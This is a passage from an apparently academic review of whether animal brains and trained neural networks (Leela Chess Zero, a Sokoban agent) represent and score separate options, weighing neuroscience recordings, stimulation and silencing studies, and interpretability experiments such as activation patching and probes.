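Beforehand, when rats paused at the fork and turned back and forth, the decoder found signs of reward in the same neurons but couldn't identify which feeder they belonged to. These signs peaked just after the rat turned in a new direction. Steiner and Redish think the rat has already decided by then and is expecting food. On their reading, the activity before the turn represents neither arm as an option.

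It isn't clear that these neurons carry scores, either. Each rat had some neurons that fired more for banana and some that fired more for fruit, in roughly similar numbers. If their firing measured how much the rat liked the food, a rat that preferred banana should have had mostly neurons that fired more for banana. The similar numbers suggest that the neurons were at least partly responding to the taste or smell of the food.

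The activity at the empty feeder could also reflect planning, because a rat that has just found nothing on the left will often do well to go right on the next lap. Steiner and Redish accept this possibility for the sustained signal at the second feeder. The decoder's output would be the same whether the rat was representing the food it had missed or the food it meant to get next. If the rat was planning, the activity would come before a choice after all, the one on the next lap.

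## Whether brains represent the value of each option

A rat's neurons can distinguish banana pellets from fruit pellets without representing which kind the rat prefers. To test whether neurons represent value, researchers need options that the animal wants to different degrees and a way to measure the difference. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had both in an experiment published in 2006, in which monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts.

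### What a drop of juice is worth

Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of juice A over one or two drops of juice B, but chooses four drops of B over one drop of A. Between one drop of A and three drops of B, it chooses each about half the time. One drop of A is then worth three drops of B to this monkey, and we can express the value of any offer in drops of B.

As Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys making such choices revealed three groups of neurons. *Offer value* cells follow the value of one of the juices on offer. *Chosen value* cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes, and *chosen juice* cells signal which juice that is. For our monkey, the groups would signal the following:

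| Offer | Value of A | Value of B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | 3 | 4 | 4 | B |
| 2 drops of A or 4 of B | 6 | 4 | 6 | A |

The offer value cells look like the scores a realist wants to find, because they signal a juice's value even when the monkey rejects it. They also seem to represent juices rather than movements. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports recordings from 786 neurons in two monkeys. The neurons' responses typically didn't depend on where each offer appeared.

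However, researchers derive the value scale from the monkey's choices, so Hayden and Niv doubt that a match between a neuron's firing and that scale can ever show that the neuron represents value. For offer value cells, the match is indeed weak evidence. Within one session, the value of A is always three times the number of drops, so a neuron whose firing follows that value might only be tracking the amount of juice. Its firing would fit equally well if the exchange rate were two or five.

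A chosen value cell provides a better test. It has to fire equally when the monkey takes one drop of A and when it takes three drops of B, whereas a neuron that tracked volume would fire very differently in the two cases. We infer the exchange rate from the choices alone, so if the neuron's firing matches it, that is evidence that the brain puts both juices on the scale we inferred. But this evidence covers only the option the monkey takes.

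Some neurons in mice track the value of an option even when the mouse rejects it. Kuwabara and colleagues let mice choose between water and sugar water, using smells to indicate what was on offer on each side. They recorded 717 neurons in the lateral orbital area, which seems to correspond to the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys. Some of these neurons fired more as the offer on one side became more valuable, whichever liquid it was and whichever side the mouse chose. These neurons must therefore represent the values of both liquids on a common scale.

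The evidence from people is less direct. In *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025) recorded 193 neurons in nine epilepsy patients, who chose between $10 later and a smaller sum immediately. The researchers used each patient's choices to estimate what the delayed $10 was worth to them, and called a choice hard if that estimate was within $1 of the immediate sum. Of 50 orbitofrontal neurons, 48 had activity that predicted the choice, and 44 had activity that predicted whether it was hard. Neither result requires the neurons to represent a separate value for each option. Patients also took longer over hard choices, so some of the activity may have reflected hesitation.

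### When a drifting neuron looks like a value

The main dispute about value neurons concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn from rewards. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change occasionally. Researchers fit a learning model to the animal's choices to estimate each action's value on every trial. They then look for neurons whose firing tracks one of the two values but not the other. Several prominent studies found that 10% to 40% of striatal neurons did so.

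Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that neurons unrelated to the task could produce these results, because action values change slowly as the animal learns and neurons' firing often drifts slowly too.

Suppose a session has four blocks of 50 trials. Going left is well rewarded in the first two blocks and poorly rewarded in the last two, while going right is well rewarded in the first and third and poorly rewarded in the others. The activity of a neuron unrelated to either value drifts so slowly that it stays high or low for a whole block, with all 16 possible patterns equally likely. Two of these patterns, high-high-low-low and its reverse, match the value of left perfectly, and two others match the value of right. A quarter of such neurons will therefore seem to follow exactly one action value.

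A standard statistical test should give false alarms for only about 10% of neurons, 5% for each value. But it treats the 200 trials as 200 independent pieces of evidence, when there are only four, one for each block.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, and compared them with action values from separate simulations of learning. The standard analysis classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons. It also detected only 42% of simulated neurons that did follow an action value, because random variation in their spikes hid many of them.

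They then did the same with recordings from real brains. The analysis classified 36% of neurons from the motor cortex of a monkey doing a different task as "action-value neurons", along with 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Neither the monkey nor the rats had made the choices from which the values came.

Doubling the number of blocks in the experiment did not lower the proportion of false alarms, because the test counts each extra trial as new evidence, even though neighbouring trials provide much the same evidence.

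A better test compares each neuron's activity with values from its own session and with values from sessions on other days. A neuron that tracks the value of going left should match the values from its own session better. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to earlier recordings of 214 neurons from the ventral striatum and a neighbouring region in rats. The standard analysis had classified 32% as action-value neurons, but only 3.6% passed the new test, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

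In the simulations, the new test found 29% of the action-value neurons, compared with 42% for the standard analysis. This difference is much too small to explain a fall from 32% to 3.6%.

### Value or a tendency to choose

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's second objection would apply even if no neuron's activity drifted. They simulated a policy learner, which never estimates the reward from either action. They also simulated neurons whose activity followed the learner's probability of choosing the first action, and then fitted a value-learning model to the learner's choices, as an experimenter would. Of these neurons, 38% seemed to follow exactly one action value.

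This happens because the probability of going left rises when left gets better and falls when right gets better. The neurons are therefore related to both values, but their firing is noisy, so a test can miss either relation. If a test detects each relation independently 30% of the time, it will find exactly one relation in 42% of the neurons and both in only 9%. A researcher who treats an undetected relation as absent will conclude that many of the neurons follow a single value.

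Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed separating the two kinds of neuron by presenting four situations in random order, each with its own cue. The random order removes the problem of drift, provided that researchers compare the neurons' activity with the actual chances of reward after the animal has learned them.

| Cue | Chance of reward on left | Chance of reward on right | Sum | Left minus right |
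|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Blue | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A neuron that follows the value of going left should respond to both the sum of the left and right values and the difference between them, whereas one that follows the tendency to go left should respond only to the difference. This is because adding the sum to the difference (left minus right) and halving the result gives the value of left. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of neurons that followed a tendency and 0.2% of drifting neurons.

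A similar doubt applies to the mouse neurons, although drift is unlikely to explain them because the offers changed at random from trial to trial. Kuwabara and colleagues compared each neuron's firing with 12 variables, but not with the difference in value between the two sides. Some neurons that followed this difference may therefore have been misclassified as offer value cells. Monkeys do seem to have such neurons. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options in turn, and many neurons signalled the difference in value when the second one appeared.

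### The signals that survived

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain. The rats had chosen between two arms of a maze, and the chance of finding water in each arm changed about every 40 trials. The new analysis used the last two seconds before the rats could set off.

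They used four tests that allow for drift. The first was the comparison with other sessions. The second made the same comparison with sessions simulated by a learning model fitted to the same animal. The other two scrambled the neural activity. Any series of spike counts can be described as a combination of slow and fast waves, and these tests kept the size of each wave but shifted its timing at random. The scrambled activity then drifts about as much as the real activity, but at different times.

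Shin and colleagues ran all four tests on simulated neurons unrelated to value, and each test gave about 5% false alarms, the expected rate. These neurons were an easier case than the wandering ones because their drift faded within about ten trials. But the scrambling tests don't depend on that simulation, since they preserve the slow changes in each real neuron.

In three of the tests, more neurons followed action values than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison with other sessions found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues think this comparison was too strict for their experiment. The better arm switched sides at the start of every block, so the values in one session tended to resemble those in another, or their mirror image. A real action-value neuron would therefore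 also match the values from many other sessions.

This is a good answer to the claim that drift explains everything, at least for these recordings. The reply to the second objection is less decisive. Depending on the area, 6% to 25% of the neurons that responded to an action value responded to both the sum and the difference. In five of the eight areas, signals for the sum and difference were stronger than those for the individual actions. Shin and colleagues found a similar mixture in monkeys whose options changed in value at random from trial to trial, so drift can't explain it.

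The brain might not need a separate neuron for each option's value. If some neurons carry the sum of the values of going left and right, and others carry the left value minus the right, another area could recover the value of going left by adding their signals. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) found that mixed signals can be separated in a similar way in monkeys. The animals could accept an offer of juice by holding their gaze still for several seconds, or reject it by looking away. Single neurons mixed information about the size of the offer and the monkey's choice, but different weighted sums of the whole population's activity separated the two. The offer-size signal appeared quickly and faded within about 1.5 seconds.

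A mixture of this kind can meet the realist's requirement for scores as long as the rest of the brain reads the separate values from it, but recordings can't show whether it does.

### Adding activity

Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested whether offer values affect choices by passing electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex. In a 2020 experiment, monkeys saw two juice offers one after the other, and the current flowed during one of them. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, says the monkeys' choices were biased towards the offer shown without stimulation, as though the current had disrupted how the brain valued the other offer.

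A second kind of bias is more informative, because offer value cells adjust to the range of offers. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, a cell's firing rises linearly with value, but less steeply when the offers cover a wider range. Suppose the value of A varies from 0 to 10 and the value of B from 0 to 5, and the cells for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times a second. One unit of value corresponds to 2 spikes a second for A and 4 for B. If a current adds 4 spikes a second to all the cells, it adds 2 units to the value of A but only 1 to the value of B, so the monkey should choose A more often.

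Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) report in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the earlier stimulation caused a bias that depended on the ranges of the offers, which they interpret as a change in the offer values. This dependence is some of the best evidence that these neurons carry scores, since we wouldn't expect a simple command to take one juice to vary with the range of offers.

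Ballesta and colleagues used much weaker currents in their own experiment, 5 to 15 microamps instead of 25 or more. Stimulation during the second offer made the monkeys' choices less consistent, but didn't change the average exchange rate between the juices. Stimulation during the first offer didn't have this effect. The monkeys had to value a juice during both offers, but could compare the two only during the second, so the researchers concluded that the current had disrupted the comparison. The monkeys didn't respond more slowly, make more errors or fall back on habits such as always choosing one side. However, they also had to remember the first offer while they looked at the second, and the current might have disturbed that memory.

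Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, stimulated 56 sites in the ventral striatum of two monkeys. The monkeys saw an object that stood for one of six amounts of juice, and could release a button to take it or wait for a second object. Stimulation made them more likely to take the first object at some sites and less likely at others. The effects averaged about zero, but they varied more between sites than chance would explain, and the direction of the effect at each site tended to stay the same throughout the session.

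Stimulation had a clear effect only for the fourth-smallest of the six rewards, which the monkeys sometimes took and sometimes refused. We would expect this if the current slightly raised or lowered their estimate of the object's value, since a small change matters only when the decision is close. But a slight push towards releasing the button would also matter only in close decisions. The current didn't affect how quickly the monkeys released the button when they had no decision to make, so it probably wasn't just moving their hands. It could still have changed their tendency to accept the object without changing their estimate of its value.

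The recordings from this area suggest that it has signals for both the object's value and whether the monkey would take it. On average, the value signals appeared first.

### Switching areas off

Researchers can also make neurons sensitive to light and then use light to silence them for a few seconds. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) describes using this method to silence the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in six rats while they chose between different numbers of flavoured food pellets. Silencing it made no detectable difference. The rats' average exchange rate between flavours changed by 0.3%, when the experiment could have detected a change of about 10%, and their choices were just as consistent as before.

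The silencing did affect another task, in which each pellet required more lever presses than the last. The rats gave up sooner, although they ate just as much when they didn't have to press for food. The same group had earlier silenced the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which stopped rats from adjusting to a devalued food but left their choices between pellets unchanged.

Kuwabara and colleagues got the opposite result. When they used light to silence the lateral orbital area in seven mice, the exchange rate between water and sugar water shifted unpredictably from session to session, and the mice chose less consistently. Most of them relied more on habits such as favouring one side. The light had no effect on three mice without light-sensitive neurons.

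They suggested that the earlier experiment on the outer part in rats had failed because the silencing was too weak. The researchers had tested the rats' choices before testing devaluation, so the virus that makes neurons sensitive to light had had less time to work. This explanation is less convincing for the experiment on the inner part. Gardner and colleagues also tested choices first, but they started seven or eight weeks after injecting the virus and saw no effect emerge over the following eight weeks.

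The difference between rats and mice doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) trained rats to choose between blackcurrant and lemon water. Silencing either the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex or the dorsomedial striatum made the rats less likely to take the larger reward. Silencing only the connections from the first area to the second had the same effect. Silencing the prelimbic cortex or the mediodorsal thalamus, which researchers have also linked to value, had no effect.

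Gore and colleagues also gave the rats a task with one cue at a time and no choice. The rats responded faster to cues for larger rewards, even when either of the two important areas was silent, so they could still tell how good a single reward would be. Either the brain also stores that information somewhere else, or these areas are needed for comparing rewards and not for valuing them.

### What a null result shows

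The values recorded in a brain area may still affect an animal's choices even if silencing that area doesn't change them. Suppose a program gives left a score of 6 and right a score of 4, and stores a copy of both scores in each of two places. It averages whichever copies it can read and picks the option with the higher average. If we erase one set of copies, the averages are still 6 and 4, so the program still goes left. But if we change one copy of right's score from 4 to 10, its average rises to 7 and the program goes right.

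The program uses both copies but still works if either one is removed. Likewise, stimulating a brain area could affect choices even if silencing it does not. Gardner and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which several circuits can support the same choice. To test it, researchers would have to silence the areas together.

Their result counts against the idea that all values pass through the inner orbitofrontal cortex on the way to a choice, but it applies only to well-trained animals. Rats that have seen the same 11 offers many times in a session might learn what to do for each one. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the region may matter more when the choices are new or changing quickly.

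If silencing a brain area impairs choice, that alone doesn't show that the area represents the value of each option, because the area might instead compare those values or pass on the decision.

### Value theories and their rivals

The value theory explains why some neurons appear to follow the value of rejected offers, and why the effect of stimulation depends on the range of each juice. Chosen value cells support the theory less than they seem to, because a policy learner with a critic would also predict the expected reward once the choice was made, without ever evaluating the alternative. Policy learning also explains neurons that follow the difference between two values, and perhaps the rats that chose normally without part of their orbitofrontal cortex. It has more trouble explaining neurons that follow an offer's value on a common scale whether or not the animal takes it, unless those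 neurons are following the difference.

Lesions raise a further problem for the value theory. Barack describes monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex that learned as well as healthy monkeys which objects brought food. If this region stored the objects' values, they should have found this learning difficult. But monkeys with damage to the central part of the region typically kept choosing the object that brought a particular food even after they had eaten their fill of that food.

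Padoa-Schioppa responds that the values an animal uses to choose may differ from those it uses to learn. Others have proposed what Barack calls the *task state theory*, that the region represents the animal's current situation and what each action would lead to, with value as only one part. This explains why some orbitofrontal neurons signal which rule is in force in a task, and why the damaged monkeys have trouble when a food loses its appeal, since they can't update what the object now leads to. However, monkeys with extensive damage to the region did as well as healthy ones on a task that required them to keep track of a strategy without any cue.

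Barack also describes a partial compromise from Eric Knudsen and Joni Wallis, who think the central orbitofrontal cortex sets up or updates the values of these situations. Other areas could then guide choices once an animal had learned a task. This fits Gardner and colleagues' results in rats, but it fits Kuwabara and colleagues' results in mice and Gore and colleagues' results in rats less well, because those animals had also learned their tasks before the researchers silenced the region.

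## Chess networks that play without search

In 2009, Barta imagined a chess program that plays well without searching. The neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is a real example. Researchers can examine this network far more thoroughly than any brain because they can record and change every number inside it.

The full engine combines this network with a search through future positions, but the network can also play by itself. It takes in a position, passes it once through its layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. The program then plays the most probable move, without trying out any moves on a copy of the board.

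### How the network arrives at a move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of the Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million adjustable numbers. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

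The network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which copy information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that determines how much information it copies from one to the other.

After the last layer, a component called the *policy head* scores each move, using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The program turns these scores into probabilities with the same formula that the policy-gradient learner used. A separate *value head* uses the lists for all 64 squares to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for the position as a whole, not for each move.

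The policy scores, like that learner's preferences, meet the four requirements for options and values only weakly, because they don't have to estimate how good any move is. The more interesting question is whether the network has options and values at an earlier stage, where they could explain why one move scores higher than another.

It might, because it learned by imitating a search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain how this works. The engine plays games against itself and repeatedly follows lines of moves from the current position. The value head evaluates each new position the search reaches, and the search averages the result into the values of the moves that led there. To decide which move *a* to follow next, it maximises

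Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) is the probability the policy head assigns it, N(a) is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a number that grows slowly during the search.

Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 tries. It has tried a quiet move 80 times, with an average value of 0.4, and a sacrifice 20 times, with an average value of 0.5. The policy head gave the quiet move a probability of 0.6 and the sacrifice only 0.1. The formula gives 0.55 for the quiet move and 0.60 for the sacrifice, so the search tries the sacrifice again. If the sacrifice ends up with 75% of the tries, training pushes the policy head towards giving it a probability of 0.75.

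This search weighs options, since it keeps a value for each move and uses those values to choose one. But it ran during the training games, using an earlier Leela network. The network that plays without search may have learned only the search's results, like the driver who follows a friend's list of turns.

A player can also choose its moves using the network's own evaluations. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared two players built from a later, larger Leela network. One played the policy head's top-ranked move. For the other, ordinary code made every legal move on a copy of the board, fed each resulting position to the network, and picked the move with the best value. This second player had a higher rating (2466 against 2374) and solved more of a set of puzzles (97.2% against 93.5%), but it needed about 20 times as much computation. It meets all four requirements,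 but code outside the network lists and compares the options.

### Looking ahead along one line

Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela's network looks ahead when it plays without search. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded line of best play. They removed puzzles that Leela got wrong and puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for the latter. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. These filters left about 22,500 puzzles.

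In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

If the network looks ahead, its activity on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6. To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered version of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or moving a piece. They chose alterations that spoiled the winning move, and for which Leela's output reflected this but the small network's hardly did. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing its activity on one square in one layer with the corresponding activity from the altered puzzle.

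In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right move (the natural logarithm of its odds) by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

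The policy head computes the score for the knight's move partly from the information at g6, so any information at h4 has to be moved to g6 first. Attention head 12 in layer 12 often moves it. When the researchers zeroed the single attention weight from the third move's square to the first move's square, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. This is an unusually large effect for one weight, since the network computes about 1.5 million of them for each position.

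Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. The researchers took puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. In each one, they identified the piece that would be standing on the third move's square and blocked the heads for that piece from carrying information out of the square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do after it arrived.

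Finally, the researchers trained a simple probe to predict the third move's destination square, given the first move's. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles.

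### A forecast is not yet a set of options

The rook's move to h4 is part of a forecast of what will happen if White plays the knight to g6. It isn't one of White's present options, because White can't give that checkmate until Black has captured the knight. Damaging the forecast makes the network less likely to play the knight move, so it has a larger role than the forecast that pointed the robot's camera. It is also present before the choice is fixed, which nobody has clearly shown for the sweeps in a rat's hippocampus.

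Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, and followed only the winning line. A human player who spots a checkmate might play it without considering other moves, and the network could be doing something similar. Their results don't show that the network represents any move it rejects, or that it scores the move it plays. They say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

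*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looks at two lines at once. Cruz filtered more than four million Lichess puzzles for those in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave high probabilities to the reply and follow-up in both lines. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded puzzles whose best line ended in checkmate, because the network seems to process those differently. These criteria left only 609 puzzles.

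With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the odds of A, and patching the square where A's first move lands raised the odds of B. This is expected, since the policy head reads each move's score from the square where it lands. Patching the square where B's *third* move lands often raised the odds of A too. This result is more informative because it suggests that the network had a forecast for each move and that both forecasts affected the output.

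These effects were smaller than those for a single line, partly because the network had divided its probability between two moves. Cruz shows their sizes only in graphs, for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. For comparison, in the three-move puzzles with a single line, patching head 12 in layer 12 again had the largest effect of any one attention head, lowering the log odds by 0.73. In the puzzles with two lines, that head carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but not between lines.

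A's probability can rise even if the network didn't compare A with B before the output. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 45%, and the other moves share 5%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, A's probability rises to 70% because the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

This is a weak objection to the idea that the network weighs options, because a minimax program without pruning also scores each move separately before comparing it with the others. Cruz's experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the network meets the first two requirements, which are that different options have separate states and that these states are present before the choice is fixed. It is weaker evidence that the network scores its options, because patching may have lowered the network's estimate of how good line B was, or it may just have scrambled the line.

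Cruz also doubts that this is planning, and says the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Head 12 in layer 12 responds strongly when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the move before it and the next move lands elsewhere. It hardly responds when the reply and the next move share a square. The same rule seems to apply whether the three moves are first to third, third to fifth or fifth to seventh in the line. Reusing a mechanism at different depths looks like planning, but we would expect a planner to respond to what a line achieves, not to which moves share a square.

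This doubt matters less than it may seem to when asking whether Leela weighs options. A network that used patterns to recognize one move as promising and another as slightly less so would still be scoring both.

### What supports each candidate move

A newer Leela network provides more evidence about rival moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a second set of components to imitate the network's layers using simpler *features*, such as one that is active on squares an enemy rook defends. They then measured how much each feature affected the probability of a given move.

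Researchers compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the two most probable moves in a position. On average, the two moves shared about 13 features, or 7% of the combined set. The overlap was 1.6% when the network gave one move a much higher probability than the other, and 8.4% when the probabilities were close. The low overlap supports the idea that the network has different states for different options. However, the network's design makes some separation likely, because its policy head reads different moves from different squares. Moves that started from the same square had a higher overlap of 13.7%.

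In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8% and ahead of a different queen capture at 26.1%. The feature for squares that an enemy rook defends was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activity from g7 to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

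The board hadn't changed, and the queen would still have given checkmate. But the experimenters had made the network misrepresent a fact about one option, a kind of error the pebble and its gullies couldn't make, and the network became less likely to choose that option.

The three moves were not independent, though. When the researchers removed the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%, while the probabilities of the other two moves fell to 1.2% and 0.3%. The scores of those two moves also dropped sharply, so a single fact about the position had supported several moves.

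### Winning moves that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues looked for rejected options in another way. They switched off everything the later layers add and applied the policy head to what was left, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped early. In some puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these *forgotten puzzles*, and collected 8,648 of them using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network replaces the right move with a quiet one.

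In one example, Black can win by sacrificing a rook on g4:

| Black's move | Probability after layer 5 | After layer 10 | After layer 13 | Final output | Value head's chance of a win once the move is on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 | 81% | 88% | 61% | 12% | 97.9% |
| Rook to f1 | 0.3% | 2% | 17% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5% | 23% | 0.9% |

The policy head normally reads only the last layer, so the percentages in the middle columns show what an experimenter can decode from the earlier layers, not numbers that the network uses there.

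The tests for look-ahead don't depend on this way of reading the layers, and their results were similar to before. Setting the weight from the third move's square to the first move's square to zero still lowered the log odds of the right move in the final output by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. Jenner and colleagues found forecasts for moves that Leela plays. These results fill a gap in that evidence by showing that Leela also has forecasts for moves it rejects, and that those forecasts affect how strongly it favours the moves.

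In 97.0% of the paper's forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move that Leela plays. This sounds as though the network scored both options and then played the one with the lower score.

But Sandmann and colleagues obtained these values, including those in the last column of the table, by making each move on the board and feeding each resulting position to the network separately. The experimenters therefore listed the options and compared their values, as outside code did for the stronger of the two players that Monroe and colleagues tested. When the network is given the puzzle position itself, its value head estimates an average chance of winning of only 21.6%. After the right move is made, the average rises to 75.6%, and in the example the estimate rises from 4.5% to 97.9%.

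So the 97.0% shows that the network can usually identify the better of two positions when given both, but it isn't evidence that the network scores the two moves while choosing between them.

Sandmann and colleagues averaged the value head's estimates after each legal move, giving more weight to moves to which the policy head assigns higher probability. The average chance of winning was 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. This match doesn't show that the network works out a position's value by averaging over its options, because the experimenters did the averaging. A value head that has learned how games tend to turn out should give about the same estimate even if it never evaluates moves separately.

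The network also fails to reproduce what the search would do. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it weighed the options and spent an average of 93.1% of its tries on the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to prefer that move. Instead, a single pass through the network gets partway to the solution but ends up with a different move.

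Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They used a formula from an older chess program to measure how much each move reduces the opponent's threats, and found a direction in the network's activity that makes it more likely to choose such moves. When they pushed the activity after layer 13 in the opposite direction, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 it had previously solved.

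This is good evidence that a preference for safety helps override the winning move. It doesn't meet the fourth requirement, because the push affects all 64 squares and can change the scores of many moves at once. This is more like changing the network's general preference for safety than changing its evaluation of one move.

A more direct test would use two lines, as Cruz did, and vary how much one of them wins. Suppose line A wins a knight, line B wins a pawn, and the network chooses A. The experimenter finds a similar board on which B wins a queen, takes the activity from the square where B's third move lands, and patches it into the network's run on the original board. If that activity carries a score for B, the network should switch to B, but it should stay with A if A wins a queen and a rook.

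## Planning and value signals in other trained networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. This makes planning worthwhile. Planning is also easier to study in Sokoban than in chess, because there is no opponent and a plan is a route that we can draw on the board.

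### Reading a route from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. It learned from rewards, with no built-in search procedure or model of how boxes move. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move. Earlier work had shown that networks of this design solve more puzzles if they get extra time before moving, behavior that looks like planning.

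Bush and colleagues counted a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

They first checked whether the network stores two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box has to go two squares right and one down to reach its target. If the network has planned this, a probe should find "right" at the box's square and the next one, "down" at the corner, and "never" on squares where the agent won't push a box.

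The probes were weighted sums of the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Each had only 160 adjustable numbers, far too few to work out a route. They did much better than similar probes given only the contents of the board at that square, which shows that the network brings information to the square from elsewhere. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because it has no information about the rest of the board. Larger probes, with 1,440 adjustable numbers, could also use the eight surrounding squares. This improved the baseline a lot but hardly improved the probes of the network, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

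The probes learned from what the agent went on to do, so they decode a forecast of the agent's route. To find a rejected option, we need a route that appears in the network and then disappears. In one example from Bush and colleagues, the decoded plan first sends a box along an obvious route that turns out to be infeasible, then switches to a longer one. In another, the plan changes which box goes to which target. These changes look like evaluation, but Bush and colleagues selected the examples and did not count how often such changes happen. An unfinished plan could also look like a bad one, and the examples include no measure of how good each route is.

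The evidence that the plans guide behaviour is stronger. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activity to represent "never" on squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
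|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, using random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Make the agent push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, using random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely from probe to probe. Just disturbing the network can therefore be enough to make the agent avoid the short route, but the trained probes worked far more often.

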